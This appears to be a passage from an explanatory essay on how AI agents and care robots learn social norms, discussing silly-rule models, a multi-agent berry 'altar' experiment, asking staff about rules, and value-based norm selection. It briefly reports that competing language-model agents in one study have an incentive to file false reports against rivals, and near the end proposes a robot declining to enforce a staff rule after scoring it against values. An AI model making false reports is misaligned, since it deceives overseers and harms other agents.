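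Neither study gives much weight to the burden on the people who have to obey. The 2018 model treats the person who decides whether to comply as an outsider and doesn't count that person's losses. In the berry experiment, giving up one harmless colour out of 24 is almost no loss because berries are plentiful. Real arbitrary rules can be more of a burden, especially for particular people. A rule that requires using the right hand gets in a left-handed person's way every day. A resident with a tremor might find it hard to tap the urn, and would then be the one the staff kept scolding.

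A robot can learn from silly rules that people already have without placing any extra burden on them. Introducing a new silly rule to help robots learn would need a much stronger justification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how robots would affect a community if they joined it in large numbers. If the robots ignored silly rules, people might have less evidence that others still enforce the important ones. Robots that enforced silly rules might make those rules more rigid.

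### Writing norms down where agents can read them

When an agent can't work out a rule, posting the rule is a more direct remedy. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm in Li and colleagues' café roughly doubled its success rate. In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues studied how "normative infrastructure" affects agents that learn by trial and error. Their infrastructure was an "altar", a visible place that showed which conduct the group approved of, and so served as a classification institution.

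In Trivedi and colleagues' simulated field, 16 agents could plant and eat berries of three colours. Half preferred red berries and half green. A berry was worth 2 points to an agent that preferred its colour and 1 point otherwise. Berries ripened faster the more one colour dominated the field, so everyone could gain if the agents agreed on a colour. But planting earned no points, so each agent was tempted to leave it to the others. An agent could also "zap" another, which took 10 points from the target.

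The experimenters trained agents under three conditions:

- With free sanctioning, there was no rule, and zapping neither cost nor earned the user anything.
- With a hidden rule, zapping an agent marked red cost the user 10 points, and zapping an agent of any other colour earned it 10. Agents took on the colour they had last planted and could turn grey after eating, so the rule rewarded punishing those who didn't plant red. No agent could see the rule itself.
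- With an altar, the same rewards applied, and a patch of three by three squares in the middle of the field displayed red berries. An agent that stepped on the patch kept its content in memory.

Agents with free sanctioning never agreed on a colour. By the end of training, over 95% of the berries were red halfway through an episode in both the altar and hidden-rule conditions. The altar group earned more throughout training, but the paper shows the difference only as a curve, which excludes what agents gained and lost by punishing others. With the hidden rule, several agents still planted other colours or ate without planting, and the group largely stopped punishing. Agents with the altar punished free riders increasingly often.

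The experiment doesn't show that the agents learned to read the altar. The altar always displayed red, so an agent could learn from the points alone to punish everyone who wasn't red. A better test would change the colour between episodes and check whether the agents' behaviour changed with it. Trivedi and colleagues list changing, conflicting and unreliable altars as future work. Hadfield's *Current Research*, a summary of her projects, describes an effort to train agents to look for such an institution in any environment they enter, which would be closer to what a care robot needs.

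The altar was also always correct, because the rewards were designed to match what it displayed. A notice in a real home may be out of date, or the staff may never have enforced it. A robot should therefore treat a notice as strong evidence of a norm, but still revise that conclusion based on how people behave.

### What a written rule leaves out

Written rules are easier to inspect and correct than norms a machine has learned from thousands of observations. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes this point about methods that train models on a list of principles. It also cites the document that Anthropic published in 2026 to guide its models, which warns that clear rules "fail to anticipate every situation" and can do harm if a model follows them rigidly. For example, a notice about the left door probably won't cover what to do if a resident falls behind it.

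Short rules can also become stricter as people pass them on. In the experiments reported in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, the first people in a chain had reason only to advise against an action, such as eating certain berries, and no information about whether it was forbidden. But learners took brief instructions like "Don't do A" to mean that the action was not permitted, and they passed on equally brief instructions. Later generations believed that the action was forbidden and expected people to be punished for it. If a nurse tells a robot not to use the left door because it sticks, the robot should record the reason too. Otherwise, it may teach a second robot that using the door is forbidden, which the nurse did not mean.

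Knowing a rule also doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies language-model agents that compete for limited rewards and are told the norms in their prompts. It lets agents report each other, and a reported agent can be removed and lose all its later rewards. The simplest version removes every reported agent, which gives competing agents an obvious reason to make false reports, and the paper then explores more robust versions.

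The person who writes the rule also has power over everyone who relies on it. In Trivedi and colleagues' berry field, a red crop gives half the agents 2 points per berry and the other half 1. A green crop would reverse this and leave the total the same. The goal of agreeing on a colour therefore can't determine which colour the altar should show, and the experimenters simply chose red.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield and her collaborators argue that people will coordinate their reactions around such an authority's decisions only if it has certain qualities, including stability, generality, clarity, neutrality and impersonal reasoning. These qualities help a group settle on one set of rules, but they don't make the rules fair. A manager could post a clear, stable and general ban on complaints, so the residents should also have a say in what the robot reads.

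### Asking people what the rule is

Often the easiest way to resolve an ambiguous reprimand is to ask what it was for, as Savarimuthu and colleagues' learner did when it couldn't tell whether the offense was eating or littering. If the learner starts with even odds between two rules and asks someone who is right nine times out of ten, one answer raises the odds of the rule that person names to 9 to 1.

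People can also explain a sanction without being asked. In a laboratory game about contributing to a common fund, *Punish and Voice* found that punishment increased cooperation when it came with a signal of the norm. If a nurse stops a robot at the left door and says "You'll wake Mr Lee", the robot can learn much more than it would from a frown.

Questions take up people's time, however, so a robot has to decide when to ask. Suppose the left door is a short cut and the other route costs the robot 2 units of time and trouble. Breaking a rule about the door would do 10 units of harm, and interrupting a nurse costs 1. If p is the probability that the rule exists and the nurse's answer is always correct, the expected costs of a single trip are:

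using the door without asking = 10p

taking the other route = 2

asking first = 1 + 2p

Asking is best if p is between 12.5% and 50%. Below that range the robot should use the door, and above it the other route. But one answer can apply to many trips. If the robot expects to make 20, the totals become 200p for the door, 40 for the other route and 1 + 40p for asking, so asking is best for any p between about 0.6% and 97.5%. A newcomer should therefore ask early about situations that will recur, even if it is already fairly sure of the answer.

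The wording of the question also matters. Hadfield reports that people judge a comment differently when asked whether it violates a forum's rule against threats than when asked whether it contains threats. She and her co-authors found that automated systems can systematically fail to reproduce human judgement if their designers overlook this difference. To learn what the staff consider a violation, a robot should ask them whether a visitor broke the noise rule, not just whether the visitor was loud.

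Questions can even uncover a norm that most people privately reject. The robot could ask each nurse whether breakfast should be quick and whether colleagues would object if she took longer. If most say no to the first question and yes to the second, the staff are upholding a rule that they wrongly think their colleagues support. But the method requires people to answer privately and honestly, and residents who expect punishment for complaining have good reason not to. A robot that only asks staff would also adopt their view of which residents the garden rule applies to.

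Much of this remains a proposal. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) calls for software agents to question their principals, the people they act for, when norms and values keep conflicting. The paper presents this as part of a research agenda and doesn't report a test of it.

### Checking a norm against stated values

A robot that has asked everyone may still have learned a bad rule. One safeguard is to score the rule against values before adopting it, a form of what Kim and colleagues describe as anchored alignment. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) presents a method of this kind for people who make rules. They list candidate norms, and the method selects the set that agrees best with a given system of values.

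Each value v consists of two functions. For any action a, α⁺(a) is the rating for performing it and α⁻(a) is the rating for not performing it, both on a scale from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). The method uses these ratings to determine whether a norm promotes the value. An obligation promotes it if the action is good to perform and bad to skip, a permission if the action is good to perform, and a prohibition if the action is bad to perform and good to skip.

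Serramia and colleagues illustrate their definitions with agents that find rubbish in their way. The three candidate norms are permission to kick the rubbish aside, an obligation to clean up rubbish that blocks the path, and an obligation to clean up all the rubbish in sight. The first conflicts with the other two, and the third makes the second redundant. The method rejects sets that contain conflicting or redundant norms, so it can choose only one of the three.

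Suppose, for example, that a permission scores α⁺ and an obligation scores (α⁺ − α⁻) ÷ 2. This is a simple formula that fits the description above, and the judgements in the table are invented.

| Candidate norm | Cleanliness: α⁺, α⁻ | Cleanliness: score | Punctuality: α⁺, α⁻ | Punctuality: score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May kick rubbish aside | −0.8, 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.4, −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
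| Must clean up rubbish in the way | 0.6, −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2, 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Must clean up all visible rubbish | 1.0, −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.8, 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

If both values count equally, the obligation to clear one's own path scores highest. If cleanliness counts four times as much as punctuality, the obligation to clean up everything scores highest, by 2.4 to 2.2. If punctuality counts four times as much, the permission to kick rubbish aside scores highest, at 0.8, and both obligations score below zero. The same judgements can therefore support any of the three norms, depending on the weights.

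To illustrate their full method, Serramia and colleagues take those weights from the European Values Study, a survey of what people in Europe value. A survey makes the source of the values explicit, but it only records what a sample of people think. Someone also has to judge every action by every value, and could choose judgements that justify whatever the home already does.

Designers would need to adapt the method for a care robot, because Serramia and colleagues assume that all the candidate norms are beneficial. If the only candidates are different ways of stopping residents from complaining, the method can only pick the least bad one. The designers would have to add permission to complain to the candidates, or let the robot adopt no norm. If the robot also scored norms against a value such as residents' freedom to speak, a ban on complaining could score badly. The robot could then decline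 to enforce the ban while still keeping a record that the staff enforce it.

### Adjusting norms and values together

A fixed list of values may become outdated, just as a fixed list of rules can, so Ajmeri and colleagues propose adjusting both. They consider sociotechnical systems, in which people and organisations act together with software agents that represent them. Such a system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms agree with its members' values. This equilibrium can break down when new members arrive, circumstances change, or people discover what they value only once they have to act on it.

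Ajmeri and colleagues propose that an organisation revise its norms from the top down while its members reconsider their values from the bottom up. A system would first need to measure how far the norms and values have diverged. The compliance rate is not enough, since people may comply because they agree with a rule or because they fear punishment. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest also tracking repeated violations, open challenges, loss of trust and how people feel about enforcement. They would let members test a norm by breaking it in small, low-risk ways and explaining why, so that the organisation can learn from dissent instead of only punishing it.

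People stop trusting norms that change too slowly, and they can't coordinate when norms or values change too fast. Ajmeri and colleagues call for models of two tipping points, one where changing values force an organisation to revise a norm and one where a norm permanently changes what people value. They haven't built or tested such a system, and some of the measurements would have drawbacks. For example, tracking residents' emotions closely enough to detect resentment would mean watching them even more.

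Equilibrium is also a doubtful goal in itself, because a community can reach it by changing either its norms or its members' values. The home could drop its rule against complaining, or the residents could come to believe that they shouldn't complain. Ajmeri and colleagues want members to reconsider their values without losing their autonomy, and they accept that some disobedience may be desirable. But a measure of agreement between norms and values couldn't, on its own, distinguish residents who had changed their minds freely from residents who had given up.
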